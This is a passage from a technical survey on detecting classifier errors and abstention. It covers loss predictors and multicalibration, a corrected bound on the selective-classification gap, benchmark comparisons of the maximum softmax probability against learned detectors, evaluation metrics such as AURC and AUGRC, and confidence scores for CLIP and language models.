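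A good loss predictor can also be used to correct the classifier's probability p, because solving the identity for q gives q = p + (predicted loss − H(p)) / H′(p). For group B, this gives 0.8 + 0.12 / (−0.6) = 0.6.

### Predicting losses and ranking errors

The repair formula fails where the slope is zero. For squared loss this happens at p = 0.5, where the loss is 0.25 whichever label is true. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for everything therefore has perfectly predictable losses, however wrong its probabilities are. Gollakota and colleagues call such points blind spots and suggest using several losses with different blind spots.

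A misclassification detector predicts a different loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. This loss is also proper, although any probability on the same side of one half as the true one scores equally well. H(p) is the smaller of p and 1 − p, and its slope is always 1 or −1, so there is no blind spot. In the two-group example, the implied error rate is 0.2 for both groups, but the actual rates are 0 and 0.4, so a detector that recognises the groups has an advantage of 0.04.

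The same algebra works with K labels if we treat "the prediction is correct" as the outcome and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as its predicted probability. A detector's largest possible advantage over the MSP is then the mean squared difference between the MSP and the true probability, given the detector's inputs, that the prediction is correct. RED learns to predict the gap between the MSP and the right-or-wrong outcome, so it targets this kind of error in the MSP.

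However, a detector can have an advantage in squared error without improving the ranking. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.9 and 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.7. A detector that subtracts 0.1 from every score has an advantage of 0.01 but leaves the inputs in the same order, as any increasing recalibration does. To accept better predictions, a detector has to distinguish between inputs to which the classifier gives the same confidence, or reorder confidence levels that are in the wrong order.

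### What the estimator is able to see

The groups a loss predictor can identify depend on its inputs. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to information and divide the third into two types.

| Access | The loss predictor reads | Where it can find a fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | p | At particular confidence levels | A recalibration curve |
| Input | p and the input | In groups defined by the input | RED |
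| Internal representation | Also the classifier's features | In groups defined by the features | ConfidNet |
| External representation | Also information from elsewhere | In groups that the input may not reveal | A detector that reads patient histories |

The classifier computes its features from the input, so they can't contain any information that the input lacks. They help a separate detector because the classifier has already done some of the computation. A small detector may be unable to work out from raw pixels that a photograph shows an animal half hidden by grass, but it may be able to read this directly from a few of the classifier's features. A more powerful detector needs those features less.

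External information is different because no amount of computation can extract it from the input. Gollakota and colleagues describe a network that screens X-rays and was trained on pooled images from several hospitals. One of those hospitals may lack the resources to train such a network, but it has its doctors' observations and its patients' histories. The network could be multicalibrated for very complicated groups of X-rays and still be wrong about a simple group, such as patients who have had the disease before. A detector with access to the records can then do better than the network's own probabilities, even if the network uses the image as well as possible. The records could also improve the diagnosis, not just the confidence estimate.

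The theorem also applies to networks that learn labels and confidence together. If the confidence head of a finished two-label network clearly beats the baseline, the prediction head has a fault that more training could have removed. Otherwise, the confidence head is redundant. Gollakota and colleagues compare this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The second network is useful during training, but by the end it should no longer be able to tell the difference. Consistent with this, Feng and colleagues found that joint training improved the labels while the learned selectors added nothing to the MSP.

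Some systems have no built-in confidence estimate to compare a separate estimator against. Segment Anything, which outlines objects in images, has a module that predicts how closely each outline overlaps the true one. This separate estimate is necessary because the outline doesn't come with a probability from which a user could calculate the overlap.

Repairing the probabilities has one practical benefit over adding a loss predictor. Users who care about different losses would each need their own loss predictor, whereas H(p) can be computed from p for any proper loss. Gollakota and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn a single classifier whose implied loss estimates are nearly as good as those of the best loss predictor in F, for every proper loss that changes smoothly enough. The proof assumes the algorithm has access to a learner that can find even weak correlations using functions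 in F.

### Tests on credit and marketing records

Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on two public data sets of customer records, one about credit-card defaults and one about a bank's marketing campaign. They trained six types of classifier: naive Bayes, support vector machines, decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and a small neural network. For each classifier, they trained four types of loss predictor to predict the squared loss from the customer's record and the classifier's probability.

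They defined 13 groups of customers in one data set and 15 in the other, using features such as occupation, education and gender. They measured multicalibration error as the largest calibration error in any group.

The loss predictors' advantage rose with this error for every type of loss predictor used. A second comparison looked at each group separately, with a neural network as the loss predictor. For naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees, which were poorly calibrated overall, the advantage was larger in the groups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall, it was negligible in every group. On these data, a separate estimator added almost nothing when it had the same information as a well-calibrated classifier.

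The results are weaker evidence about groups than about calibration in general. The classifiers on which loss predictors had a clear advantage were miscalibrated overall, so a loss predictor could have gained something by using p alone. Only the advantage that remains after recalibration could come from recognising groups. Gollakota and colleagues gave every loss predictor the full record and did not recalibrate the classifiers first, so it isn't clear how much would remain.

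Anyone with held-out data can still use the procedure as a practical check. They can fit an ordinary regression model to the classifier's losses and compare its predictions with H(p) on new examples. If the regression predicts the losses better, the inputs where the two disagree show where the probabilities need correcting.

### When the classifier's form is too restricted

Correcting the probabilities is not always possible within the classifier. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) studies systems that learn a classifier and a rejection function together, each from its own set of allowed functions. Thresholding the classifier's confidence is a special case, and the paper shows that it can be inadequate when the set of allowed classifiers is small.

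Suppose each input is a single number x, and the three values −4, −1 and 1 are equally common. The label is always negative at −1 and always positive at 1. At −4 it is positive 40% of the time. The classifier can only choose a threshold and label everything above it positive. The best threshold is 0, which correctly classifies every input at −1 and 1 and 60% of those at −4.

The usual confidence score for such a classifier is the input's distance from the threshold, which is 4 for the unreliable inputs and 1 for the others. The unreliable inputs therefore get the higher score. At a coverage of two thirds, the system accepts all the inputs at −4 and half of the rest, and 20% of the accepted predictions are wrong. Accepting inputs at random would give an error rate of 13%. A second threshold, which accepts everything above −2, has the same coverage and gives no errors.

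The rejection function is as simple as the classifier, but their thresholds must be at different points. A probability that rises with x, as in logistic regression, can't be used for both classification and rejection, because it would have to be 0.4 at −4 and 0 at −1. A more flexible classifier could represent these probabilities, and then Chow's rule would need no separate rejection function. A frozen classifier is the most restricted case, since its set of allowed functions contains only one.

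### The gap to a perfect ranking

A multicalibration error shows that a better estimate exists, but users also want to know how many more errors the system makes than necessary. Rabanser and Papernot measure this with the selective-classification gap, which compares the system with an oracle that accepts all of the classifier's correct predictions before any wrong one. If the classifier has accuracy a, the oracle's accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c ≤ a and a/c when c > a. The gap at coverage c is the oracle's accuracy minus the system's, and averaging it over all coverages gives the E-AURC.

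They divide the causes of the gap into five terms:

- **Label noise**: the error rate that even the best possible labels would have on the accepted inputs.
- **Approximation**: the shortfall of the classifier's labels compared with the best possible ones.
- **Ranking**: the accuracy lost because the score accepts the wrong inputs.
- **Sampling**: the random error from measuring on n examples, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
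- **Everything else**, mainly imperfect training and distribution shift.

Each term has a different possible remedy, such as repeated labelling for noise or a larger network for approximation. With a frozen classifier, a better score computed from the same inputs can raise accuracy at a given coverage by at most the ranking term. If the ranking term is small, a new detector would help little, even if the gap is large.

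For two labels, let η be the true probability of label 1 and η_h the true probability that the classifier's label is correct. The paper defines the first three terms as

noise = mean of (1 − max(η, 1 − η)) over accepted inputs

approximation = mean of |η_h − η| over accepted inputs

ranking = mean of η_h over the best inputs − mean of η_h over accepted inputs

where "the best inputs" are the share c with the highest η_h. Its theorem states that the gap is at most the sum of these three terms, before sampling error and shift.

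### A counterexample and a repair

The bound is false as printed. A counterexample is a classifier that always outputs label 1 on two equally common kinds of input, for which the true probability of label 1 is 1 and 0.1 respectively. Its accuracy is 0.55. At a coverage of 0.55, even accepting inputs in a perfect ranking by η_h means accepting all of the first kind and a tenth of the second. The accuracy on the accepted inputs is then 0.505/0.55, or about 0.918, which is about 0.082 below the oracle's accuracy of 1.

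The ranking term is zero. The approximation term is also zero, because η_h and η are equal whenever the classifier outputs label 1. The second kind of input makes up an eleventh of those accepted and has a noise of 0.1, so the noise term is about 0.009. The bound is too small by a factor of nine.

The printed approximation term compares the wrong quantities. It is zero whenever the classifier outputs label 1, however bad that label is. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the classifier correctly outputs label 0 for an input that is certain to have that label.

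A longer proof in the paper's appendix keeps the same terms. It also assumes that the share of inputs on which the classifier is certain to be right is at least as large as its accuracy. That assumption fails here, where the share is 0.5 and the accuracy is 0.55. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, states the same definitions and bound.

Defining the approximation term as the accuracy lost against the best label repairs the bound:

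approximation = mean of (max(η, 1 − η) − η_h) over accepted inputs

In the counterexample, the best label for the second kind is 0, which would be right 90% of the time instead of 10%. The term is 0.8/11, or about 0.073. Adding the noise gives 0.082, which equals the gap.

The repaired bound is correct but can be very loose. Its noise and approximation terms add up to the error rate among accepted predictions, which is never smaller than the gap, so the bound would hold without the ranking term. In the earlier example, where the classifier outputs 0.8 for two groups, the gap at 50% coverage is 0.2. The noise and ranking terms are each 0.2, so the bound is 0.4. It counts the poor ranking twice because accepting the wrong inputs also raises the noise term.

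Calculating the first two terms over the best inputs instead of the accepted ones avoids this. In the same example, the best inputs are group A, so the noise and approximation terms are both zero and the ranking term of 0.2 accounts for the whole gap. With this change, the three terms add up exactly to the gap at any coverage up to the classifier's accuracy. The division into causes is therefore still valid despite the error in the theorem, although calculating the terms for real photographs requires knowing η.

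### What changed the gap on CIFAR-100

Rabanser and Papernot's experiments mostly vary one cause at a time and measure the whole gap, so they don't depend on the faulty bound. On CIFAR-100, they compared four ways of obtaining confidence with three networks. The ensemble averages the outputs of five separately trained networks. The figures come from the thesis. Lower is better for both E-AURC and expected calibration error (ECE).

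| Network | Measure | MSP | Temperature scaling | Self-Adaptive Training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | E-AURC | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| Small convolutional network | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | E-AURC | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-18 | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | E-AURC | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
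| WideResNet-50 | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the small network's calibration error but left its E-AURC nearly unchanged. The ensemble had the lowest E-AURC in every case. Replacing the small network with a ResNet-18 lowered the E-AURC by 0.053, more than twice as much as the ensemble did.

Only the MSP and temperature scaling share the same predicted labels. Self-Adaptive Training and the ensemble change the classifier as well as the score, and E-AURC also varies with accuracy. Their lower values may therefore come partly from more accurate predictions, so the table can't show how much of the gap a better detector would close on the original network.

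Label noise also had a large effect. Rabanser and Papernot used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 relabeled by human annotators, and found lower selective accuracy on images that the annotators disagreed about more. They saw the same pattern when they tested Gemma 3, an open language model with 4 billion weights, on the multiple-choice MMLU benchmark. Its E-AURC was 0.107 overall, 0.018 on the quarter of questions they classed as easiest and 0.316 on the quarter they classed as noisiest. They sorted the questions by agreement between people and language models, so the noisiest quarter probably also contains questions that have a clear answer but are hard for the model, and a better detector could help with those.

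### A detector that reads the features

Rabanser and Papernot directly tested whether a separate estimator can find something that the MSP misses. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images. After every epoch, they trained a small network on the other 20% to predict from the classifier's 512 features whether each label was wrong. They then compared its squared error with that of 1 − MSP on the test images. Feng and colleagues' comparison did not include this kind of detector.

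On CIFAR-10, the advantage hardly changed from the first epoch to the last for any method. On CIFAR-100, it grew considerably for the plain MSP and for temperature scaling but stayed about the same for Self-Adaptive Training and the ensemble. On StanfordCars, the MSP and temperature scaling again left a lot of room for improvement, Self-Adaptive Training left some, and the ensemble left almost none.

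These results suggest that an ordinary network's features contain information about its errors that its MSP does not capture, at least on data sets with many classes. It is uncertain how much of this information would help a system choose which predictions to accept. Rabanser and Papernot report changes in squared error since the first epoch, and correcting general overconfidence can account for part of such a change. Temperature scaling had removed little of the ResNet-18's overconfidence on CIFAR-100. Comparing the AUROC of the detector with that of the MSP on the same labels would settle the question.

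They argue that the advantage also limits the ranking term to at most √(2 × advantage) at every coverage. This is too strong at low coverage. Suppose a classifier is always right on 1% of inputs and right half the time on the rest, but has the same confidence, 0.505, in all of them. The largest possible advantage is about 0.0025, so the ranking term should be at most 0.07. But at 1% coverage, a perfect ranking would accept only the inputs the classifier always gets right, while ranking by its confidence amounts to a random choice, which is right 50.5% of the time. The ranking term is therefore 0.495.

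Their proof omits a division by the coverage and contains a step that is valid only when the classifier outputs label 0. When these errors are corrected, ranking by a confidence score lowers accuracy at coverage c by at most √(largest possible advantage) / c compared with the optimal ranking. If that advantage is small, the ranking is therefore nearly optimal when the system accepts most inputs, but a system that accepts only a few can still gain a lot from a better detector.

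## What large comparisons of detectors found

Developers of a new detector usually report experiments in which it beats the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The detector may rank predictions better, but its advantage may also come from a more accurate classifier, extra tuning or a lucky training run. Larger comparisons that control for some of these other causes have mostly found the MSP hard to beat.

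### Holding the predictions fixed

A method that changes the classifier also changes the errors its detector has to find. Suppose a classifier makes ten errors in 100 predictions, and its score ranks the correct prediction higher in 80% of pairs of one correct and one incorrect prediction, which is an AUROC of 0.80. A new training method adds a confidence output but turns ten correct predictions into errors, which all receive the lowest scores. If the ranking otherwise stays the same, the AUROC rises to 0.90, although the classifier makes twice as many errors.

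In *On the performance of uncertainty estimation methods*, Cattelan and Silva removed this effect by keeping the test-set predictions fixed and varying only the confidence score. They used two network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each, they trained a single network, an ensemble of four networks, and a network that runs ten times with dropout on and averages the outputs.

An ensemble offers scores that a single network does not, such as how much its networks disagree. If four networks each give a label a probability of 0.80, the average is 0.80. If they give 0.99, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.56, the average is also 0.80, but the networks disagree. Many researchers consider being able to measure this disagreement the main benefit of an ensemble.

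With the predictions fixed, however, the MSP of the averaged output matched or beat the disagreement scores over most of the risk-coverage curve. On CIFAR-100 it was the best choice for the ensemble of four. Part of the ensembles' good results therefore comes from labelling more images correctly. Cattelan and Silva left out detectors that need training, so their experiment does not test ConfidNet or similar methods.

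A fair comparison needs both fixed predictions and the same labelled tuning data for every score. Dadalto and colleagues' detectors lost most of their lead over the MSP without labelled tuning data. Repeated training runs also matter; Kalita and Singh used three seeds for each configuration and resampled classifiers, seeds and images to calculate their confidence intervals.

A new signal also needs to be compared with all the signals already available. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) does this by fitting two logistic regressions. The first uses the classifier's margin and its disagreement across altered copies of the image, and the second adds a statistic from saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the classifier. The difference in AUROC between the two models measures what the saliency maps add.

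### One score on 523 classifiers

Galil and colleagues reversed the fixed-prediction experiment by comparing 523 public ImageNet classifiers while mostly using the same score, the MSP. The best result came from a vision transformer that reached 99% accuracy on its most confident 47% of images and 95% on its most confident 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach either accuracy at any coverage.

Distillation, in which a network learns to imitate the outputs of another, improved AUROC and calibration more than the other training methods compared. It often helped even when the imitated network was much worse on both measures. Larger and more accurate networks did not always rank their errors better. In one family of architectures, AUROC rose with size while calibration got worse, and in another the opposite happened.

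These results can guide the choice of a classifier, but they don't show which detector to add to it. They also depend on using the MSP as the confidence score. With the plain MSP, EfficientNet-V2-XL's error rate never fell below 5%. When Cattelan and Silva normalised its logits, it could accept 55.3% of the images with a 2% error rate, compared with 61.9% for the best vision transformer in the original survey. Most of the apparent difference between the two architectures therefore arose because the plain MSP worked badly for EfficientNet.

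### Testing several kinds of shift

Before 2022, researchers tested misclassification detectors mostly on images like those in the training data, and tested methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs mostly on images of new classes. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested both groups of methods in one benchmark. They trained classifiers on six data sets and compared twelve scores on convolutional networks and nine on vision transformers. They averaged most results over five training runs.

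The test images included familiar ones, corrupted ones, new varieties of known classes and objects from new classes. For example, a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears might be given an image of a kind of ape missing from its training data, or of a meerkat. It can still label the ape correctly, but any label it gives the meerkat is wrong.

The next table shows the AURC, multiplied by 1,000, of five scores on convolutional networks. Lower values are better. The iWildCam data set contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and its shifted test set comes from cameras in new places.

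| Test images | MSP | MSP, averaged over dropout runs | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers, abstention output | DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 |
| iWildCam, new places | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 88.8 | 100 |

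The three learned scores beat the plain MSP on CIFAR-10, where their developers had also tested them, but did much worse on the wildlife photographs. Across all the data sets, either the plain MSP or its dropout average was best or close to best, except on images of new classes. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats these simple baselines over a realistic range of failures.

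The benchmark does not fully isolate the scores from the classifiers, because Deep Gamblers, the confidence branch and dropout averaging also change the predictions. The researchers chose this deliberately, since a user wants few undetected errors, however that is achieved. For instance, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than dropout averaging on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout averaging made the labels more accurate and had the lower AURC. Someone with a frozen classifier cannot improve its labels this way, so the comparison is less relevant to them.

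### A rounding error that weakens the MSP

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make the MSP look worse than it is. With two labels, a logit margin of 18 gives an MSP of about 0.99999998, and a margin of 25 gives a value even closer to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic both round to exactly 1, so the two predictions tie.

Ties caused by rounding matter most for accurate, very confident networks. On CIFAR-10, the MSP of a vision transformer had an AUROC of 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. For a convolutional network, it was 0.937 in both cases. A new score computed directly from the logits avoids these ties, so it can appear to beat the MSP by several percentage points without containing better information. Converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax removes the problem, and raising the softmax temperature reduces it.

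### Why the measure can decide the winner

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC because it combines the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking in one number. Two years later, Traub and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, argued that AURC combines them badly and proposed the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) instead.

Generalized risk divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, not just the accepted ones as selective risk does. If a system accepts eight of ten predictions and two of those are wrong, its selective risk is 0.25 and its generalized risk is 0.20. AUGRC averages the generalized risk over all coverages, and for a classifier with accuracy a it equals

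AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)²

The second term is the value for a perfect ranking, and the first is the penalty for wrongly ordered pairs. To interpret the sum, draw two inputs at random and use the confidence in the first as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the system accepts the second input and gets it wrong. (Traub and colleagues describe it as the chance that two random inputs are both errors, or that one is an error with higher confidence than a correct prediction. That chance is twice the AUGRC.)

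Suppose a frozen classifier makes ten predictions, three of which are wrong, and two detectors rank all ten. Detector P puts the errors in places 1, 9 and 10, and detector Q puts them in places 4, 5 and 9.

| Measure | Detector P | Detector Q | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.667 | 0.571 | P |
| AUGRC | 0.115 | 0.135 | P |
| AURC | 0.324 | 0.215 | Q |
| Selective risk at 30% coverage | 0.333 | 0 | Q |
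| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 0.125 | 0.250 | P |

AURC ranks Q above P because P's most confident prediction is wrong. This error gives P a selective risk of 1 at the lowest coverage and 1/2 at the next, which together make up almost half of its AURC. AUROC and AUGRC count only how many correct predictions each error outranks. Neither ranking is right for every user, since Q is better for a hospital that automates only its easiest 30% of cases and P is better for one that automates 80%.

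For a single frozen classifier, AUGRC and AUROC always rank detectors in the same order, since accuracy is constant in the AUGRC formula. The rankings can differ when the classifiers differ. A classifier with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.0140, while one with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80 has an AUGRC of 0.0108. The first has the better AUROC, which doesn't account for accuracy, but the second lets through fewer errors on average.

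Traub and colleagues recalculated the earlier benchmark's results with both AURC and AUGRC. On five of the six data sets, which of the 13 scores were in the top three depended on the measure. In one case on CIFAR-10, Deep Gamblers had more accurate labels and a better AUROC than the entropy of a dropout ensemble, yet AURC ranked it lower, mostly because of four very confident errors out of 446. Several of the highly confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or had the wrong label in the data set, so AURC can magnify the effect of a few labelling mistakes.

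### Eighteen methods on 44 data sets

Pugnana and colleagues ran a broader comparison of methods that can abstain, on 20 image data sets and 24 tabular ones. They tuned the settings on each data set, although closely related methods shared settings to save computation. They evaluated the methods at seven target coverages between 70% and 99%.

Each error rate was divided by the error rate of always choosing the most common class, so that results from data sets of different difficulty could be combined. The table gives the averages for data sets with more than two classes. SELE and REG train the classifier on half of the training data and a separate error estimator on the other half. REG's estimator predicts the classifier's loss, while SELE's learns to rank predictions with high losses as more uncertain than those with low losses.

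| Method | Relative error at 99% coverage | Relative error at 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, average MSP | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Ordinary network, MSP | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| SELE | 0.252 | 0.217 |
| REG | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The ensemble's relative error is about 8% lower than the ordinary network's at both coverages. The advantage is already present when the system abstains on few inputs, which supports Cattelan and Silva's view that ensembles help mainly by classifying better.

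SELE and REG, which resemble the separate detectors that engineers add to a frozen classifier, came last. Their error at 99% coverage was probably high because the classifier had less data, but that does not explain why abstaining more often helped them so little. Between 99% and 70% coverage, the ordinary network's relative error fell by about a third, SELE's by 14% and REG's not at all. REG's absolute error rate may still have fallen, because the error rate of always choosing the most common class can also fall on the accepted inputs. But a separate estimator is not enough by itself, even with plenty of data held out for it.

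Many of the differences between the 18 methods were not statistically significant. Depending on the coverage and the type of data, between 8 and 14 methods were tied for first place, and the ensemble always had the best average rank. The researchers calculated each result on 100 random resamplings of the test data without retraining the networks, so these tests give little information about how much retraining would change the order.

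A system can also have a low average error rate while accepting disproportionately few examples of a rarer class. In seven two-class data sets, the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the examples. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods reduced its share among accepted inputs to less than half its original share. With SelectiveNet, the share fell to 37.5% of its original value, so a class that made up 20% of all inputs would make up 7.5% of those accepted. Two methods designed for unequal classes, which abstain when the score for the rarer class falls between two estimated bounds, kept the share almost unchanged.

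### Errors on familiar inputs and inputs from new classes

A method that recognises unfamiliar inputs well can still be poor at finding ordinary errors. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the average of a class, adjusted for how the features vary together. Jaeger and colleagues included this distance because it had recently given excellent results for unfamiliar images with vision transformers. The table compares it with the MSP on the same type of transformer, again by AURC × 1,000.

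| Training data | Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Familiar | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Familiar, plus new classes from TinyImagenet | 255 | 222 |
| CIFAR-100 | Familiar, plus house numbers | 456 | 470 |
| SVHN | Familiar | 4.02 | 5.21 |
| SVHN | Familiar, plus digits left out of training | 147 | 124 |
| iWildCam | Familiar | 86.1 | 188 |
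| iWildCam | Familiar, plus animals left out of training | 267 | 360 |

The rows with new classes exclude the classifier's errors on familiar images, so the score only had to separate correct predictions from unfamiliar objects. The distance did better than the MSP on two of these tests, but was worse at finding errors on all three sets of familiar images. The results for the wildlife photographs and the house numbers show that distance is not better at detecting every kind of unfamiliar object either.

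The largest logit shows a similar reversal on convolutional networks. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, it did better than the MSP when the test included TinyImagenet objects (an AURC of 270 compared with 321, where lower is better), but worse on familiar images alone (87.6 compared with 70.2). The overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, can help to identify an unfamiliar object but is a poor guide to whether the classifier has confused two familiar ones.

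Researchers who study unfamiliar inputs often claim to make classifiers safer, but they score a method only on whether it identifies images unlike the training data. This test rewards the method for rejecting an ape of a new breed even when the classifier labels it correctly, and penalises it for rejecting an ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong. Jaeger and colleagues recommend scoring detectors on how well they identify a classifier's actual errors whenever those errors matter.

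### Newer results and medical images

In recent comparisons, the MSP still performs best on familiar images. Kalita and Singh tested convolutional networks with newly trained last layers on four data sets. The MSP had an average AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.804 for the largest logit and 0.784 for the energy score, which combines all the logits and is popular for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Averaging the MSP over five separately trained last layers was only slightly better than using one, at 0.854 against 0.851 on three of the four data sets.

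CANARY, which adds a feature distance to the maximum softmax probability (MSP), rarely did worse than the MSP alone under distribution shift. The older conclusion therefore holds better for scores that replace the MSP than for scores that correct it.

A change of source can matter a lot for medical images. CAMELYON-17, one of the data sets in Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, contains images of lymph node tissue. Its shifted test set comes from a hospital that supplied no training images. The figures are AURC × 1,000.

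| Network and score | Familiar hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MSP | 10.1 | 143 |
| Convolutional, ConfidNet | 5.04 | 132 |
| Convolutional, Deep Gamblers' abstention output | 4.08 | 218 |
| Transformer, MSP | 0.09 | 62.5 |
| Transformer, MSP averaged over dropout runs | 0.05 | 304 |
| Transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 1.23 | 95.1 |

For each type of network, the confidence score that did best at the familiar hospitals did worse than the MSP at the new one. AURC can't show how much of this came from the ranking and how much from lower accuracy, because Deep Gamblers and dropout also change the classifier. ConfidNet beat the MSP at both the familiar and new hospitals, the opposite of its result on the wildlife photographs. But results for convolutional networks varied so much between training runs that the researchers used ten runs instead of five.

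In Kalita and Singh's retinal scans, the shift is instead in how common each diagnosis is. Healthy eyes make up 47% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. The convolutional networks labelled about 63% of the test scans correctly, and the MSP had an AUROC of 0.778, compared with 0.892 on photographs of outdoor scenes. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.782 on the scans, and the energy score had 0.767. Choosing another score computed from the logits would therefore make little difference on these scans, whereas on the outdoor scenes the energy score was 0.206 below the MSP.

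Kalita and Singh also cite a benchmark of medical image classifiers under distribution shift in which no single score was always best. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) notes that, for chest X-rays, researchers have widely studied how accuracy drops between hospitals but have paid less attention to how confidence changes. A hospital therefore still needs its own labelled scans to find out whether a detector beats the MSP there.

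## Detectors for large pretrained models used as classifiers

The classifiers compared so far learned a fixed set of labels from examples, but large pretrained models can classify without that step. The user writes out the possible labels, and a language model picks one, or a vision-language model finds the one that best matches an image. The model's confidence then depends on the input, the wording of the labels, and which alternatives are listed.

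### The probability of an answer letter

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or symbol) that could come next. To use it as a classifier, a user can list the options as (A), (B) and so on, and ask for a letter. The letters' probabilities replace an ordinary classifier's softmax outputs, and the largest one is the confidence score. If A has a probability of 0.45, B has 0.15 and other tokens share the remaining 0.40, rescaling the probabilities of A and B to sum to 1 gives A 0.75 and B 0.25.

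*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested the calibration of models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tasks, and adding five solved examples to the prompt improved their calibration.

These results depended on the format. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the chosen answer instead of its letter. Kadavath and colleagues would not expect good calibration if the model did not see the options first, because it could split an answer's probability among several wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

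Replacing the last option with "none of the above" also greatly reduced accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Giving the models twenty solved examples did not help. A model only has to compare concrete answers to choose among them, but to choose "none of the above" it has to judge whether each one is right. The largest model did better when the researchers presented one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false. Its probabilities were then well calibrated except near zero and one, where it was overconfident.

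Many language models are further trained on human ratings, which tends to concentrate their probability on a few responses. The study included only one such model. It was badly calibrated, but using a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tasks.

A user who can't see token probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. If it answers only in multiples of ten, the score has at most eleven values, so many predictions tie. Kadavath and colleagues tried training a model to state such percentages, but early experiments showed no major gain on new tasks.

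### Similarity between an image and a label text

CLIP, a vision-language model, turns an image and each label text, such as "a photo of a husky", into vectors of the same length. The similarities between the image vector and the label vectors serve as logits. Dividing them by a temperature τ, learned in pretraining, and applying softmax gives the label probabilities. The largest probability is the maximum concept matching (MCM) score, the counterpart of the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

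Suppose τ is 0.01 and a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "husky" and 0.27 to "cat". The MCM score is 0.95. Adding the label "American Eskimo dog", with a similarity of 0.295, lowers the score to 0.60 although the prediction is unchanged, which is reasonable because the task is now harder. But adding "sled dog" instead, with a similarity of 0.30, would lower the score to 0.49 even if both "husky" and "sled dog" were true. Rewording a label can also change the score, because it changes the text's vector. A threshold chosen for one list of labels may therefore be wrong for another.

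### ViLU: a detector that reads the labels

A detector for such a model can use the label texts. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim et al., 2025) trains a small network to estimate the probability that a frozen model's prediction is wrong. The network takes three vectors from the model: one for the image, one for the text of the predicted label, and a weighted mixture of all the label texts, with weights that depend on the image. The mixture's length doesn't depend on the number of labels, so the detector also works with new label lists.

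The training labels mark each prediction as correct or wrong, as is usual for frozen classifiers. Each wrong prediction gets a weight of ln(1 + correct/wrong), where "correct" and "wrong" are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions in the current batch. With four correct predictions for every wrong one, the weight is about 1.6.

The table shows AUROCs for detecting CLIP's errors. The vision-only detector predicts the classifier's loss from the image alone, in the manner of ConfidNet. BayesVLM estimates how uncertain the similarities are. Flowers102 contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower.

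| Data set | MCM | Rel-U | Vision-only detector | BayesVLM | ViLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.899 | 0.862 | 0.966 | 0.926 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.827 | 0.810 | 0.803 | 0.870 | 0.915 |
| Flowers102 | 0.866 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.873 | 0.987 |
| Food101 | 0.864 | 0.818 | 0.827 | 0.878 | 0.948 |
| ImageNet | 0.808 | 0.751 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.895 |

These gains are much larger than those of most detectors on ordinary classifiers. One likely reason is that CLIP was not trained on these data sets' labels, so its errors on their training images should resemble its errors on new ones. It also mislabelled an average of 37% of the test images across 13 data sets, so a detector has many errors to learn from. On ImageNet, ViLU needed only 2.5% of the training data to beat MCM.

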